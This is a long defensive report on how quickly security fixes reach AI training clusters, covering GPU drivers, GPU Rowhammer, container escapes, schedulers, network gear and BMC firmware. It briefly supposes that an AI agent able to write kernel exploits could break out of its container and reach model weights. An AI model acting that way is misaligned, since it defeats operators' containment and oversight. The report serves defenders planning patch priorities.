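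One large bulletin doesn't establish a trend, and the number of CVEs is a rough measure of how much code was flawed. The security company LevelBlue compared two builds of the Windows driver, from before and after the May fixes, in *Reversing NVIDIA's CVE-2026-24190*. It found security fixes in 19 of the 35 routines it examined. Fourteen routines had lacked the same check, and LevelBlue assigns all fourteen to a single CVE.

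One driver update contains all the fixes in a bulletin, so a large bulletin takes no more work to install than a small one, but skipping it is more dangerous. If an AI model has a 2% chance of building a working exploit for any given flaw, independently of the others, its chance of exploiting at least one of eight unpatched flaws is 1 − 0.98⁸, or 15%. With 98 flaws, the chance is 1 − 0.98⁹⁸, or 86%. The increase would be smaller for a Linux cluster, because not every flaw affects every operating system and configuration.

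Exploits can also appear between periodic bulletins. In September 2026, someone using the name Chaotic Eclipse released a demonstration exploit for an NVIDIA memory-corruption flaw. *Chaotic Eclipse Released A PoC For NVIDIA GreenSection Memory Corruption Zero-Day* (Paganini, 2026) reported the release on September 7, which was 23 days before NVIDIA's September driver bulletin.

On October 1, 2026, NVIDIA began publishing security bulletins on GitHub in machine-readable formats, although not yet for every product line. Operators can use these files to match new fixes to their machines automatically. Attackers can use the files too, but they gain less because they could already study the patches.

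AMD is the other large supplier of GPUs for AI, and its Linux driver, amdgpu, is part of the Linux kernel. Fixes go through the kernel's public development process and usually reach operators in their distributor's kernel updates, though AMD also offers driver packages alongside ROCm, its software for GPU computing. An operator with AMD GPUs can build a corrected kernel as soon as a fix is public, without waiting for AMD or the distributor. But attackers may see the fix before most operators have a package to install. NVIDIA publishes its open kernel modules as finished releases, which gives attackers less advance notice but makes operators wait for NVIDIA. Owners can't repair the firmware on either company's GPUs.

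### From NVIDIA's release to the cluster

After NVIDIA releases a fix, it often has to pass through other companies. A Linux distributor may repackage the driver. A cloud provider builds it into images, the ready-made disks from which tenants start their machines. A server or software maker may test that its own product works with the new version. Each step takes time, and an old image can bring a flaw back, because a new machine started from that image gets the old driver even if every other machine is up to date.

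NVIDIA shortens operators' testing by fixing several driver branches at once, so an operator can stay on the branch it has already tested and take a comparatively small update. For example, heise online's *Malicious code gaps in Nvidia GPU drivers closed* lists corrected Linux drivers for October 2025 in the 535, 570 and 580 branches.

Fixed code may be public before the flaws are announced. The Windows driver with the May 2026 fixes, version 596.36, dates from April 28, according to TweakTown's *NVIDIA issues Security Bulletin for GeForce users*. NVIDIA's bulletin followed about three weeks later. OSG (2026), a consortium that shares computing capacity among research institutions, dated its own advisory May 18. The public record of one flaw, CIRCL's *CVE-2026-24190 (GCVE-0-2026-24190)* (2026), appeared on May 26, so an operator whose scanner relied on CVE records might not have learned of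 it until four weeks after the fixed driver came out.

During those weeks, attackers could already compare the fixed driver with its predecessor. LevelBlue's older build dates from April 16, so unrelated changes had little time to accumulate. LevelBlue knew what the bulletin said and doesn't report a working exploit, so its analysis shows only that the fixes could be found. Time-to-exploit is counted from disclosure to first attack, so it would have been negative for an attack in early May, even though a patch was already available.

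After the announcement, operators have to decide how urgent the flaws are, and outside ratings may not help much. TechRadar gave the worst May flaw a score of 8.8 and OSG rated the driver flaws high, but Cybersecurity Help rated all 15 low. The ratings probably differ because an attacker must already be able to run a program on the machine. That requirement is an obstacle on a personal computer, but every user of a research cluster already meets it.

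Dassault Systèmes, which makes engineering design software, provides dates for the qualification stage. Its *January 2026* (2026) gives February 10 as the date it certified a driver with the January 2026 fixes, 10 to 40 days after the bulletin, depending on the day in January the bulletin came out. Its *July 2025 NVIDIA Software Driver Fix Security Vulnerabilities* (2025) gives September 3 for the July 2025 fixes, a delay of 34 to 64 days. These figures are for workstations and virtual desktops. An AI developer's delay may be much shorter because the developer can test a driver against its own training code without waiting for a software maker.

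| Fix | From | To | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2024-0132 | First fix, September 2024 | Report of the full fix, February 13, 2025 | About 5 months |
| NVIDIAScape | Bulletin, July 15, 2025 | CVE record, July 17 | 2 days |
| July 2025 driver flaws | Bulletin, in July | Acceptance by Dassault Systèmes, September 3 | 34–64 days |
| January 2026 driver flaws | Bulletin, in January | Certification by Dassault Systèmes, February 10 | 10–40 days |
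| May 2026 driver flaws | Fixed Windows driver, April 28 | Advisory from OSG, May 18 | 20 days |
| CVE-2026-24190 | Fixed Windows driver, April 28 | CVE record, May 26 | 28 days |

Sometimes an operator doesn't know whom to ask about a patch. In *NVIDIA GPU Display Driver Security Bulletin (CVE-2026-24187)*, a post on NVIDIA's developer forum, an operator of Dell GPU servers asked whether it had to patch the worst of the May flaws. Dell's support had sent the operator to NVIDIA, but the operator had no NVIDIA support licence.

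### Bit flips in GPU memory

Some attacks exploit the memory chips, and a driver update may not stop them. These chips store each bit as a small electric charge, in rows of tightly packed cells. Rowhammer attacks repeatedly read one row, which can disturb the charge in neighbouring rows until some of their bits flip. If a flipped bit is in a table that controls which memory a program may use, the attacker's program can gain access to memory it should not reach.

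In 2025 researchers at the University of Toronto demonstrated GPUHammer, the first Rowhammer attack on an NVIDIA GPU. It flipped 16 bits per gigabyte on an RTX A6000, a workstation card. Error-correcting code (ECC) stopped the attack, and NVIDIA spent a year advising customers to turn it on, according to *Another Rowhammer attack has been detected* (Amir, 2026). ECC stores extra bits so that the GPU can repair one flipped bit in a small block of memory and detect two.

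The same team's GPUThor attack, disclosed in August 2026, defeats ECC. In tests on four workstation cards with ECC off, it flipped 72,000 to 377,000 bits per gigabyte, according to The Hacker News' *New GPUThor Rowhammer Defeats ECC on NVIDIA RTX A6000* (2026). At such rates, three flips occasionally fall in the same block, and ECC then makes a wrong correction without a warning. The researchers used the attack to gain full control of the host.

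With ECC on, a day of hammering one section of an A6000's memory caused 11 errors that ECC detected but couldn't repair, and one that it missed. Each detected error stopped all work on the card until a reset. An operator who monitors error counts should therefore have several chances to notice the attack, although memory in a large cluster also fails for ordinary reasons. The detected errors are enough for an attacker who only wants to disrupt work.

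All four cards use GDDR6 memory. The GPUs that train the largest models use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is built differently, so these flip rates don't apply to them. Companies that develop software or serve smaller models on GDDR6 cards are more directly affected and may remain exposed until they replace the hardware. As compensating controls, the researchers recommend that operators avoid sharing a GPU between tenants, monitor ECC errors and restrict untrusted GPU programs.

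### When one company owns every job

Wiz considers container escapes most dangerous in managed cloud services that run customers' own containers, where different customers can share a server. It had earlier used similar escapes to reach customer data at Replicate and DigitalOcean. An AI developer that runs only its own jobs on its own cluster doesn't share servers with outsiders, so it might conclude that it can patch the toolkit late.

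Wiz points out that attackers who aren't customers can still get code into a container by tricking a developer or tampering with a repository of container images. AI developers' images usually include many open-source packages, so outsiders write much of the code that runs in them. Attackers have already used older escape flaws this way. In June 2026, CISA warned that attackers were exploiting CVE-2022-0492, a four-year-old Linux flaw that iThome lists under container escapes. The security company Kaspersky had already reported that attackers used it in a supply-chain attack, which reaches victims through software they install.

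Within the company, hundreds of researchers might be allowed to run experiments while only a few can copy the weights of the best model. If a researcher's container shares a host with a job that has those weights in memory, the researcher, or anyone who has stolen the researcher's account, could escape the container and reach the weights. AI agents pose the same risk. Anthropic, for example, ran its model in a container to search for software flaws, and a model that can write kernel exploits might be able to break out.

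A cluster disconnected from the internet still needs patching. The operator who asked about the May flaw on NVIDIA's forum ran a closed network and wondered whether a flaw that requires local access needed a patch. Wiz says internet exposure is irrelevant to which machines should be patched first for NVIDIAScape, because the exploit arrives inside the container image. A closed network does make it harder to bring in a malicious image and to take model weights out, so its machines can reasonably wait longer for patches than others, but not indefinitely.

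A developer with its own cluster should first patch the hosts that run public images, AI agents or code from many users. Hosts that run only images the company has built and checked can wait for the normal rollout. Wiz also recommends adding at least one stronger barrier than containers, such as a virtual machine. An attacker who escapes the container then controls only that virtual machine and needs another flaw to reach the host.

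## Schedulers, fabric managers and network cards

An attacker who escapes from a container gains control of one server. A few programs in a cluster have authority over all the servers, so an attacker who takes over one of those programs doesn't have to break into each server separately.

A scheduler has broad authority over a cluster because it runs other people's programs. Slurm has a central controller and a background program on every server. The background program has administrator rights so it can start jobs for any user, and it accepts messages authenticated with the cluster's secret key. An attacker who takes over the controller or steals the key can run any program as any user on any server.

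Kubernetes keeps a central record of which containers should run where, and a background program on each server starts the ones assigned to it. Some tools, such as those for monitoring, need to run on every server, so Kubernetes has a standard feature for this. An attacker who can edit the record could use the same feature to start a container on every server, with full access to that server. The record also holds passwords and access keys, which Kubernetes calls Secrets.

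Add-ons to Kubernetes often have broad rights too. One example from October 2026 is Dell's Container Storage Modules, which connect Kubernetes to Dell's storage systems. According to 三村 (2026), in *Dell CSMにCVSS 10.0の脆弱性、認証不要でストレージ基盤を管理者制御*, two flaws with the maximum CVSS score of 10.0 could let someone without an account gain administrator rights over the storage. Other critical flaws in the modules could give an attacker administrator rights on the Kubernetes servers or reveal Secrets. An operator with a fully patched copy of Kubernetes could still have lost the cluster through these flaws.

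A provisioning controller prepares servers before the scheduler can use them. It typically installs the operating system, applies firmware settings and wipes servers between tenants. To do this, it needs access to the servers' BMCs. It also sets what each server boots from, so an attacker who controls it can install altered software on any server it manages.

A fabric manager configures the fast network that connects the servers. On InfiniBand, a type of network common in training clusters, it gives every port an address, works out the routes and writes them into the switches. It also divides the network into partitions that can't reach each other. A fabric manager doesn't start programs on servers, so taking it over is less useful for stealing weights than taking over a scheduler. But an attacker who controlled it could cut off servers in the middle of a training run, or move a machine into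 the run's partition, where traffic is usually unencrypted.

### A credential built into the controller

NVIDIA Infrastructure Controller provisions bare-metal servers. On September 22, 2026, NVIDIA disclosed 14 flaws in it, one critical, five high-severity and eight medium-severity, according to Security NEXT's *「NVIDIA Infrastructure Controller」に複数の脆弱性* (2026). The critical flaw, CVE-2026-65113, scored 9.8. It is a hard-coded credential, meaning a password or key that the developers wrote into the software.

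An attacker needs very little skill to use such a flaw. Anyone with a copy of the software can search it for the credential, and a credential that works on one installation will probably work on the others. An attacker could therefore have a working exploit within minutes, with or without AI. The other flaws included a sensitive function that didn't require a login, faulty certificate checks, and inputs that could let an attacker pass commands to the database or the operating system. Exploits for these flaws should also work on most installations without changes.

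All versions up to 1.9 were vulnerable, and the fixes came in version 2.0. NVIDIA usually fixes several driver branches at once, but an operator on version 1.9 of the controller had to move to a new major version. The controller can reinstall every server in the cluster, so upgrading it without testing would be reckless. In the meantime, the operator could restrict access to the controller to a few administrators' machines, or even switch it off. Training jobs already running shouldn't need it, but nobody could use it to put repaired servers back into service until it was switched back on.

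Provisioning mistakes can also spread to many machines without an attacker. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-24218* (2026) describes one in DGX OS, the operating system for NVIDIA's own servers. The factory copied one base image, including its SSH host key, onto many systems. A server uses this key to prove its identity when an administrator connects, so an attacker who obtained it from one server could impersonate the others. A corrected image only helps machines installed from it later, so operators also have to replace the keys on existing servers.

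### Fixes to Unified Fabric Manager

NVIDIA's fabric manager for InfiniBand is Unified Fabric Manager (UFM). In late August 2026, NVIDIA fixed five flaws in UFM Enterprise. *NVIDIA Releases Security Fixes for UFM Enterprise and DGX Spark* (Do Son, 2026) lists them in the web interface, the plug-in management interface, user management, the diagnostic tools and session management, where NVIDIA had hard-coded a cryptographic key. Do Son found no confirmed attacks and no public exploit at the time.

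The worst flaw, CVE-2026-24170, scored 8.8, but its public record is inconsistent about whether an attacker needs an account. The description lists the attacker as an authenticated user. The score breakdown, which stack.watch's *NVIDIA UFM Ent Auth Bypass* reproduces, lists no required privileges, only access to a neighbouring network. The 8.8 matches the breakdown, since the CVSS formula would give 8.0 if the attacker needed an ordinary account and everything else stayed the same. This doesn't show which statement is wrong, so operators should assume that no account is necessary.

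An operator doesn't need to stop a training run to update the fabric manager, because InfiniBand switches keep forwarding traffic along their existing routes while the manager is down. The operator still has a reason to be quick, because during that time new machines can't join and nothing reroutes traffic around a broken link.

### Ray and the flaw its maintainer disputes

Ray is an open-source framework that runs a Python program across many machines. CVE-2023-48022 records that a remote attacker can run any code through Ray's job submission interface. According to the record, reproduced in Tenable's *CVE-2023-48022*, Anyscale, the company that maintains Ray, considers the report irrelevant because the documentation says Ray isn't meant for use outside a strictly controlled network.

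Anyscale's argument has some merit, because a scheduler is meant to run the code it is given, and an "exploit" for Ray is an ordinary job submitted by someone who shouldn't have access. The dispute is over whether Ray should check who is submitting the job or leave that to the surrounding network. Leaving it to the network works for operators who have read the documentation and set up their firewalls correctly.

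Most static scanning tools didn't alert their users to the Ray vulnerability because its CVE was disputed, according to *Thousands of publicly exposed Ray servers compromised* by the security company Oligo. Oligo found that attackers had already broken into thousands of Ray servers around the world. MITRE's *ShadowRay* dates this campaign to between September 2023 and March 2024 and names education, cryptocurrency and biopharmaceuticals among the sectors affected.

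Oligo first detected a second campaign in early November 2025, according to eSecurity Planet's *ShadowRay 2.0 Exploits Ray Vulnerability to Hijack AI Clusters*, and the attackers used the hijacked clusters to mine cryptocurrency. SecurityWeek's *Two-Year-Old Ray AI Framework Flaw Exploited in Ongoing Campaign* reports that they also used malicious code written by a language model. By then more than 230,000 Ray servers were reachable from the internet, up from a few thousand at the time of the first campaign, according to Oligo's *ShadowRay 2.0*. That figure counts exposed servers, not compromised ones, and Ray's growing popularity may explain much of the increase. But operators were still leaving servers exposed after eighteen months of publicity.

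Patch latency is meaningless for a flaw that nobody intends to fix. A reachable server stays exposed until the operator blocks access, and a report on overdue patches won't list the server because no patch is planned.

An AI developer will probably keep Ray on an internal network, but this gives limited protection. Without a login, Ray accepts commands from any user or program that can reach it, including someone who has stolen a researcher's account or an AI agent whose container can reach the same network. The operator can put a separate login in front of the interface and give each team its own Ray cluster, so that access to one cluster doesn't give access to every server.

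### Network cards and the switches they connect to

NVIDIA writes the firmware for its ConnectX network cards and BlueField DPUs, but cards sold under a server maker's name often need that maker's version, so an operator may have to get it from the server maker. AhnLab's *NVIDIA Product Security Update Advisory* lists fixes that NVIDIA published in September 2025 for two flaws in DOCA, its software for DPUs and network cards. Dell's *DSA-2026-119* (2026), an advisory for PowerEdge servers, covers the same two flaws, so Dell's customers waited at least three months for it after the flaws became public. Dell's *DSA-2026-121* (2026) covers another ConnectX flaw with a 2025 CVE number.

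A network card's link is down while the card resets to load new firmware, and a training job that depends on the link will normally fail. A DPU's own processor and operating system may restart as well. If the server reaches its storage through the DPU, it also loses access to that storage.

Restarting a switch affects every server connected to it. In many training clusters, each GPU has its own network card with a single cable to a switch, and a server's eight cards connect to eight different switches. Restarting a switch connected to 32 servers therefore cuts off 32 GPUs, one in each server. But a job that uses all eight GPUs in each server can't continue without them, so it stops on all 256 GPUs.

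Attackers can also move from a server to a switch. In August 2026 NVIDIA fixed three high-severity flaws in its switch software, all of which it had found itself, according to Security NEXT's *NVIDIAのネットワークOSに複数の脆弱性* (2026). One of them, in Cumulus Linux, may let an attacker run code on the switch without logging in by sending a malformed message in LLDP, the protocol that devices use to identify themselves to directly connected neighbors. Switches don't normally forward these messages, so the attacker needs control of a directly connected device. In a cluster, that could be any server on which someone has used a GPU driver flaw to become administrator. Where nothing depends on LLDP, operators can disable it on the ports that face servers until they install the update.

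### Why versions have to match

Network cards and switches work together on some functions, such as choosing routes and slowing down senders when a link is congested. Newer firmware at one end may use a feature that the older version at the other end handles differently. This mismatch often reduces speed or causes occasional stalls, which are hard to trace in a run across thousands of GPUs. Vendors therefore test particular combinations of card firmware, driver and switch software, and operators try to use only those combinations.

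Some software must be updated together. On servers where NVLink switches connect the GPUs, a separate NVIDIA program, also called Fabric Manager, configures those switches. On many server models, its version must match the GPU driver's, so a security update to the driver means updating this program too.

NVIDIA reduces the problem by maintaining several branches, as it does for its drivers. AhnLab's September 2025 bulletin lists four fixed versions of BlueField firmware for a single flaw, one for the current branch and three for long-term support branches. AhnLab's *NVIDIA (License System) Products February 2026 Security Update Advisory* (2026) lists six affected version lines of switch software. The operator has to find the right version for each device.

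The bulletins come out on different dates, though. AhnLab's *Security Update Advisory for NVIDIA (Networking Bluefield ConnectX) Products* (2026) dates a set of network card fixes to July 28, bringing the total to five NVIDIA updates relevant to a training cluster in about nine weeks.

| Bulletin in 2026 | Product | Where the operator installs it | What the update interrupts |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 28 | BlueField and ConnectX | Every server with an affected card | The card's links, and sometimes the server |
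| August 18 | Cumulus Linux and NVOS | Every affected switch | Traffic through the switch |
| August 25 | UFM | The fabric manager's own machines | Changes to routes |
| September 22 | Infrastructure Controller | The controller's own machines | Preparation of servers |
| September 30 | GPU driver | Every GPU server | All work on the server's GPUs |

An operator that tested each update separately would have repeated much of the same work five times. Waiting to test them together would have saved effort but left the July network card flaws unpatched until at least October. Operators would do better to update the two management products immediately, because they run on only a handful of machines, and to test the others together where their severity allows.

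### How much a switch update contains

Dell's switch operating system, SmartFabric OS10, shows why testing takes time. stack.watch's *Dell Smartfabric Os10* lists two flaws that Dell disclosed on November 13, 2026, and fixed in version 10.6.0.10. The more serious one, with a severity score of 7.5, let a remote attacker with a low-level account run commands on the switch. The site had counted seven OS10 flaws in 2026 by then, down from 17 in 2025, which suggests a light and shrinking workload.

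But the seven are all flaws in Dell's own code. OS10 also contains Linux and many open-source libraries, each with its own flaws. Dell's *DSA-2026-161* (2026), for example, covers five flaws in three libraries that handle web requests, encryption and data formats. Fixes for these arrive in the same release as everything else, so an operator can't install only the fix for the command flaw, and any of the other changes might affect how the switch handles traffic.

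The number of fixes in a release is a poor guide to the work of applying it. HPE patched 72 flaws in its networking products in October 2026, eight of them of maximum severity (Arghire, 2026, *HPE Patches Dozens of Critical Flaws in Networking Products*). However many fixes a release contains, the operator has to check that links come up, routes are correct and a training job runs at full speed. With more changes, a check is more likely to fail and the cause is harder to find.

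These tests also recur often. Dell's *DSA-2026-034* (2026) announced version 10.6.0.7 on the 10.6.0 branch of OS10 in January, and the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security (2026) listed 10.6.0.8 in April. In one week of February, Dell also published updates for two other OS10 branches and for the NVIDIA card software on its servers, according to the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Dell security advisory (AV26-156)* (2026). An operator with this equipment could have had to test new software for both the switches and the cards connected to them.

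Branches can also make it unclear who needs an update. In September Dell disclosed a flaw, scored 9.8, that could let an attacker without an account steal a session on the switch. The record lists all versions before 10.6.1.3 as vulnerable. Taken literally, that includes every release on the 10.6.0 branch, but the record lists no fix for that branch. Operators on it would have had to ask Dell or move to a newer branch.

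### Which of these a developer can repair

When Slurm or Kubernetes needs only a small fix, a capable operator could build the patched version, try it on a test cluster and restart the controller within a few hours, usually while jobs keep running. An operator that rents a managed Kubernetes service depends on the provider to patch the control plane.

UFM Enterprise, OS10 and the firmware on network cards come from their vendors as finished products, so the operator can only restrict access and wait for a patch. But SONiC, another operating system for switches, is open-source. Dell sells its own distribution, which received a security update in May 2026, according to the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Dell security advisory (AV26-480)* (2026). A large operator can build SONiC from source, but the part that controls the switch chip usually comes from the chip's maker as compiled code.

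Most of Ray's users gained little from having the source code. Any of them could have added a login, but they would have had to maintain the change through every new release, and most of their scanners didn't indicate that they needed one.

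## How a firmware fix passes from chip vendor to server maker to fleet

A firmware fix usually passes through three companies before an operator can install it. Each keeps its own modified copy of the code, so each has to merge the fix, rebuild the firmware and test it.

The fix starts with whoever wrote the flawed code. In UEFI firmware, Intel or AMD writes the routines that start the processor and memory, and much of the rest comes from the open-source project EDK II. In BMC firmware, the flawed code may come from OpenBMC or the maker of the BMC chip. The fix may be only a few lines long, and its author typically tests it on a reference board, a sample design for companies that build their own boards.

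The fix goes next to the firmware supplier. AMI, Insyde and Phoenix sell UEFI firmware to server makers, and AMI also sells a BMC package called MegaRAC. A supplier's code may have diverged from the original years ago, so an engineer often has to adapt the fix by hand, once for each version the supplier still maintains. The supplier then sends the corrected code, often under an embargo, to the server makers, which hold the keys to sign it.

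The server maker has the most to do. It based each server model's firmware on the supplier's latest version at the time, then added code for that board, such as where the temperature sensors are and how fast the fans should turn. Its engineers merge the fix into each model's firmware and rebuild it. They then check that the server starts with every processor and memory type it supports, that the baseboard management controller (BMC) still controls the fans, and that the update installs over older versions. The maker signs and publishes the firmware only after these checks pass.

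Some servers come through a fourth company. Thomas-Krenn, which sells servers based on ASUS and Supermicro products, tests those companies' updates again before offering them to its customers. According to Thomas-Krenn's *Safety instructions for AMI MegaRAC SPx CVE-2024-54085*, customers who need a newer version sooner can download it from ASUS or Supermicro. The cloud provider or data-centre operator then runs its own tests and starts the rollout.

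### Why one fix becomes many builds

Firmware has to match its board. Gigabyte's *AMI MegaRAC SPx Redfish Authentication Bypass Vulnerability* (2025) lists four corrected versions for one BMC flaw. Three are for the same BMC chip on different boards: those with a VGA port, those with a Mini DisplayPort, and those with Arm processors. The fourth is for a newer chip.

In January 2025, Supermicro listed 103 products and ten firmware versions for a different BMC fix. If a dozen makers each needed four to ten versions of a fix from a shared supplier, together they would have to build roughly 50 to 120 versions and test them on hundreds of boards.

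Makers also number their versions differently, which can cause a scanner to miss vulnerable firmware. AMI's vulnerable versions run from 12.0 up to 12.7 and from 13.0 up to 13.5, while one of Gigabyte's corrected versions is 12.61.35. A scanner that applied AMI's range to Gigabyte's numbers would treat 12.61.34 as safe, because 61 is higher than 7.

A maker doesn't release a fix for all its models at once. Lenovo's *Multi-vendor BIOS Security Vulnerabilities (November, 2024)* (2024) gives version numbers for some fixes and only target dates for others. For one desktop model, the target was March 31, 2025, at least four months after the notice.

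### One AMI flaw at five makers

The security company Eclypsium found a flaw, CVE-2024-54085, in AMI's MegaRAC BMC firmware. It let anyone who could reach a BMC over the network skip the login and create an administrator account. The attacker could then install malware on the server, damage its hardware or keep it restarting indefinitely. The flaw has the maximum CVSS score of 10.0. According to SecurityWeek, millions of devices use AMI's firmware, including some from Dell, HPE, Lenovo and NVIDIA, though not all of them had this flaw. The vulnerable machines Eclypsium tested included the HPE Cray XD670, a server with eight GPUs for training AI models.

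AMI released its fix on March 11, 2025, according to a news report republished by CISO2CISO. The table shows when server makers followed, along with NetApp, which sells storage systems that contain the same BMC firmware.

| Maker | Products | What the maker did | Date in 2025 | Days after AMI's fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPE | Cray XD670 | Published a bulletin with the fixed version | March 11 | 0 |
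| Lenovo | Affected servers | Apparently released the fix | April 17 | 37 |
| ASUS | Four motherboards | Announced the fix | April 23 | 43 |
| Gigabyte | Servers and motherboards in four groups | Listed the fixed versions | April 25 | 45 |
| NetApp | Four StorageGRID models | Released the fix | July 30 | 141 |
| NetApp | Five HCI models | Decided not to fix them | May 15 | No fix |

The median for the five makers that produced a fix is 43 days. The sample is small and leaves out makers that published no dates, which may have been slower.

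HPE had a fixed build 41 days before AMI's public release, presumably because AMI had shared the fix under an embargo. HPE's corrected firmware dates from January 29, according to Cyware's *Critical Vulnerability in HPE Cray Servers Poses Authentication Bypass Threat* (2025). The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security (2025) dates HPE's bulletin to the same day as AMI's fix.

The ASUS figure depends on the date used. The files are dated March 12 to March 28, but customers seem to have been able to download them only in the week of April 23, when ASUS announced them, as Toulas (2025) reported. If the files were ready on those dates, customers waited almost four weeks for finished firmware. Gigabyte's real delay may be longer than 45 days, because Gigabyte said in its notice that the files "will be available" but gave no date.

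NetApp first had to find out which of its products contained the vulnerable code. Its revision history starts on March 28 (NetApp, 2025). On April 4 the company listed eight StorageGRID models as affected. On April 23 it cleared four of them because their BMC firmware wasn't vulnerable, so customers with those four may have spent up to 19 days preparing for an update they didn't need.

Eclypsium had published a working demonstration before ASUS announced its fix. Eclypsium's *Remotely Exploitable AMI Vulnerabilities Introduce Risk In Cloud Infrastructure Supply Chain* says exploits are not hard to write, partly because the firmware files aren't encrypted. CISA added the flaw to the KEV catalogue on June 25, 106 days after AMI's fix, so the first observed attack came at most 106 days after disclosure. Network World's *AMI MegaRAC authentication bypass flaw is being exploitated, CISA warns*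 reported that some companies were still waiting for complete patches then.

CISA gave US federal agencies until July 16 to act, according to the National Vulnerability Database entry *CVE-2024-54085*. An agency with the affected StorageGRID models couldn't meet that deadline by patching, because the fix came out two weeks later. It could instead follow NetApp's advice to unplug the BMC's network port or restrict access to it. Neither step interrupts the storage service, but unplugging the port prevents operators from using it to repair the machine remotely.

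### From available to installed

All the dates in the table show when a fix became available, and installation can come much later. A BMC update takes planning and, according to Eclypsium, downtime. An implant called iLOBleed, discovered in 2021, infected HPE servers through a flaw that HPE had patched four years earlier. *Supermicro server motherboards can be infected with unremovable malware* (Goodin, 2025) reports that the victims hadn't installed the patch, so an earlier release from HPE wouldn't have helped them.

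Eclypsium warns that new equipment almost always ships with old firmware, so a fully patched cluster can become vulnerable again when the next delivery arrives. A replacement motherboard from a storeroom poses the same risk. Operators can avoid this by updating each machine before connecting it to the shared management network.

### Supermicro's three attempts

Even an installed fix may not work. Supermicro's January 2025 release was meant to correct CVE-2024-10237, a flaw that Alexander Tereshkin of NVIDIA had found in how BMCs check new firmware. The signature covers only certain parts of a firmware file, and the BMC read the list of those parts from the file itself. An attacker who altered the list could make the BMC accept altered firmware. That firmware would stay in place even if the operator reinstalled the operating system and replaced the drives.

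Supermicro's fix restricted what the list could contain. Ivanov (2025) explains in *Broken Trust* that these restrictions blocked the attack NVIDIA had demonstrated but not a variation on it. Ivanov's employer, the firmware security company Binarly, also found a similar flaw in another version of the check on other Supermicro boards.

The next fix failed too. Matrosov and Pagani (2026), in *Broken Trust*, a conference talk with the same title, give the sequence:

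| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| January 2025 | Supermicro releases its first fix |
| May 2025 | Binarly gets around it and finds the similar flaw |
| September 2025 | Supermicro releases fixes for both |
| October 2025 | Binarly gets around both |
| January 2026 | Supermicro releases a third set of fixes |

On one of the boards that Binarly examined, the second fix had removed the restrictions added by the first. Ivanov (2026) concludes in *Have you patched?* that the third set of fixes works. An operator that installed each release on the day it came out would still have had vulnerable BMCs for another year. Prompt installation wasn't enough with NVIDIA's first fix for its container toolkit either.

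The release dates don't guarantee that customers could get the files. In September, Supermicro said it had updated the firmware and was testing it on affected products, but Binarly's chief executive, Alex Matrosov, told Goodin that Binarly couldn't find the files on Supermicro's website. For the third round, Supermicro warned that some boards might need a transition version first, which would mean installing two updates.

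These flaws are less urgent than the MegaRAC flaw because the attacker must already have administrator access to the BMC. But a login bypass like that one provides this access, and an attacker who combines the two can hide in firmware, where the operator is unlikely to look. Supermicro kept the same signing key, so the old, vulnerable firmware still has a valid signature. Other checks currently prevent it from being reinstalled, but Matrosov and Pagani caution that this could change.

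### An OpenBMC fix without a CVE number

Companies can also fail to notice that a fix they need exists. On February 23, 2026, a researcher using the name binreaper privately reported four flaws in bmcweb, the web server in OpenBMC. Three let someone without an account crash the server or exhaust the BMC's memory. The fourth let people log in with certificates that the BMC should have rejected, but only in a non-default configuration.

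OpenBMC has a procedure for reviewing fixes privately and sharing them with vendors before publication, which gives the vendors time to prepare their own updates. Fixes for two of the four flaws went into the public code on April 21, 57 days after the report, but only one came with a security advisory. The other two flaws, including the one binreaper considers the most severe, had no fix by May 14. An earlier change to the certificate-checking code could have led an auditor to think the login flaw was fixed, but it only changed how the code handled capital letters.

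On May 14 binreaper asked for a CVE number for the flaw in the advisory, and Ed Tanous, one of bmcweb's maintainers, replied that as far as he knew there wouldn't be one. This matters because vendors' security teams and operators' scanners mostly look for CVE records. When binreaper searched the National Vulnerability Database, several Linux distributors' lists and a database of open-source flaws, the flaw was in none of them.

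Intel's download site still offered BMC firmware from January 2026 with the vulnerable web server. Intel closed binreaper's report about it, saying that flaws in open-source projects it contributes to may fall outside its reward programme. The public fix was only 23 days old on May 14, and most makers took longer than that to fix the MegaRAC flaw, so the old file alone isn't evidence of neglect. The concern is that no CVE record would prompt Intel to replace the file later. Intel discontinued its public version of OpenBMC in 2024, but servers that run it are still in use.

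This is binreaper's own account, but binreaper doesn't blame the maintainers. According to binreaper, OpenBMC's security responders are unpaid, and nobody involved was responsible for making sure a fix reached the vendors' customers.

### Measurements across many makers

Matrosov and Pagani describe Binarly's collection of 80,000 UEFI firmware files, which spans more than ten years and includes every major vendor. Binarly tracks about 10,000 device models with at least one release in the past four years. For a quarter of them, the last release was more than two years old, and Binarly considers these models to have reached end of life.

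Of the firmware released in 2025, 98% contained at least one high-severity flaw, although the average number of flaws per file was falling. That number comes from Binarly, which sells tools that look for such flaws, and an attacker can't necessarily reach every flaw a tool detects. Still, the figure suggests that even the latest UEFI release is likely to contain serious flaws.

Matrosov and Pagani don't give a median time for a fix to reach a server maker's customers. Calculating one would require the dates of the supplier's fix and every maker's release for many flaws. Until someone publishes that data, the 43 days for the MegaRAC fix are a rough guide at best.

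### What a large buyer can change

A company that orders ten thousand servers can negotiate firmware terms before it signs the contract. The most valuable term is probably a deadline for fixes. Suppose a maker releases a fix 43 days after disclosure and the operator takes another 10 days to install it on every server. The operator would save 5 days by installing it twice as fast, but 43 days if the maker released the fix on the day of disclosure, as HPE did.

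The contract has to define what counts as a fix. Gigabyte could have met a deadline for publishing a notice with no firmware ready, and Supermicro's first release would have met a firmware deadline even though it didn't close the flaw. A better clause would require signed, downloadable firmware for every model the buyer owns. The maker would also have to give the fix to the flaw's finder or another outside tester before release, and repeat the old tests on each later version. A strict deadline could lead a maker to test less, which would make the operator's own tests more important.

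A buyer with access to the source code can check a fix for itself and start testing before the server maker has finished. To get that access for a commercial package like MegaRAC, the buyer needs an agreement with the supplier or the server maker. It also needs the code specific to its boards.

If the servers also accept the buyer's key, the buyer can build its own firmware. An owner that installs OpenBMC's latest code every week, as Meta does, would have received both April fixes within about a week, even though the flaws had no CVE numbers and the owner didn't know they existed. But the owner must then test every board instead of relying on the server maker to do it, and a mistake could disable many machines at once. This is hard for most AI developers to justify unless they run many identical servers.

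A component inventory, often called a software bill of materials, lists the components in a firmware file and their versions. With accurate inventories, NetApp might have identified its affected products in hours instead of weeks. Buyers can sometimes make a partial inventory without the maker's help. For example, binreaper identified the version of bmcweb in Intel's firmware from text inside the file. But a buyer that compared its inventory only with CVE records would have missed the OpenBMC flaws, so buyers should also follow the advisories and code changes of the projects they depend on.

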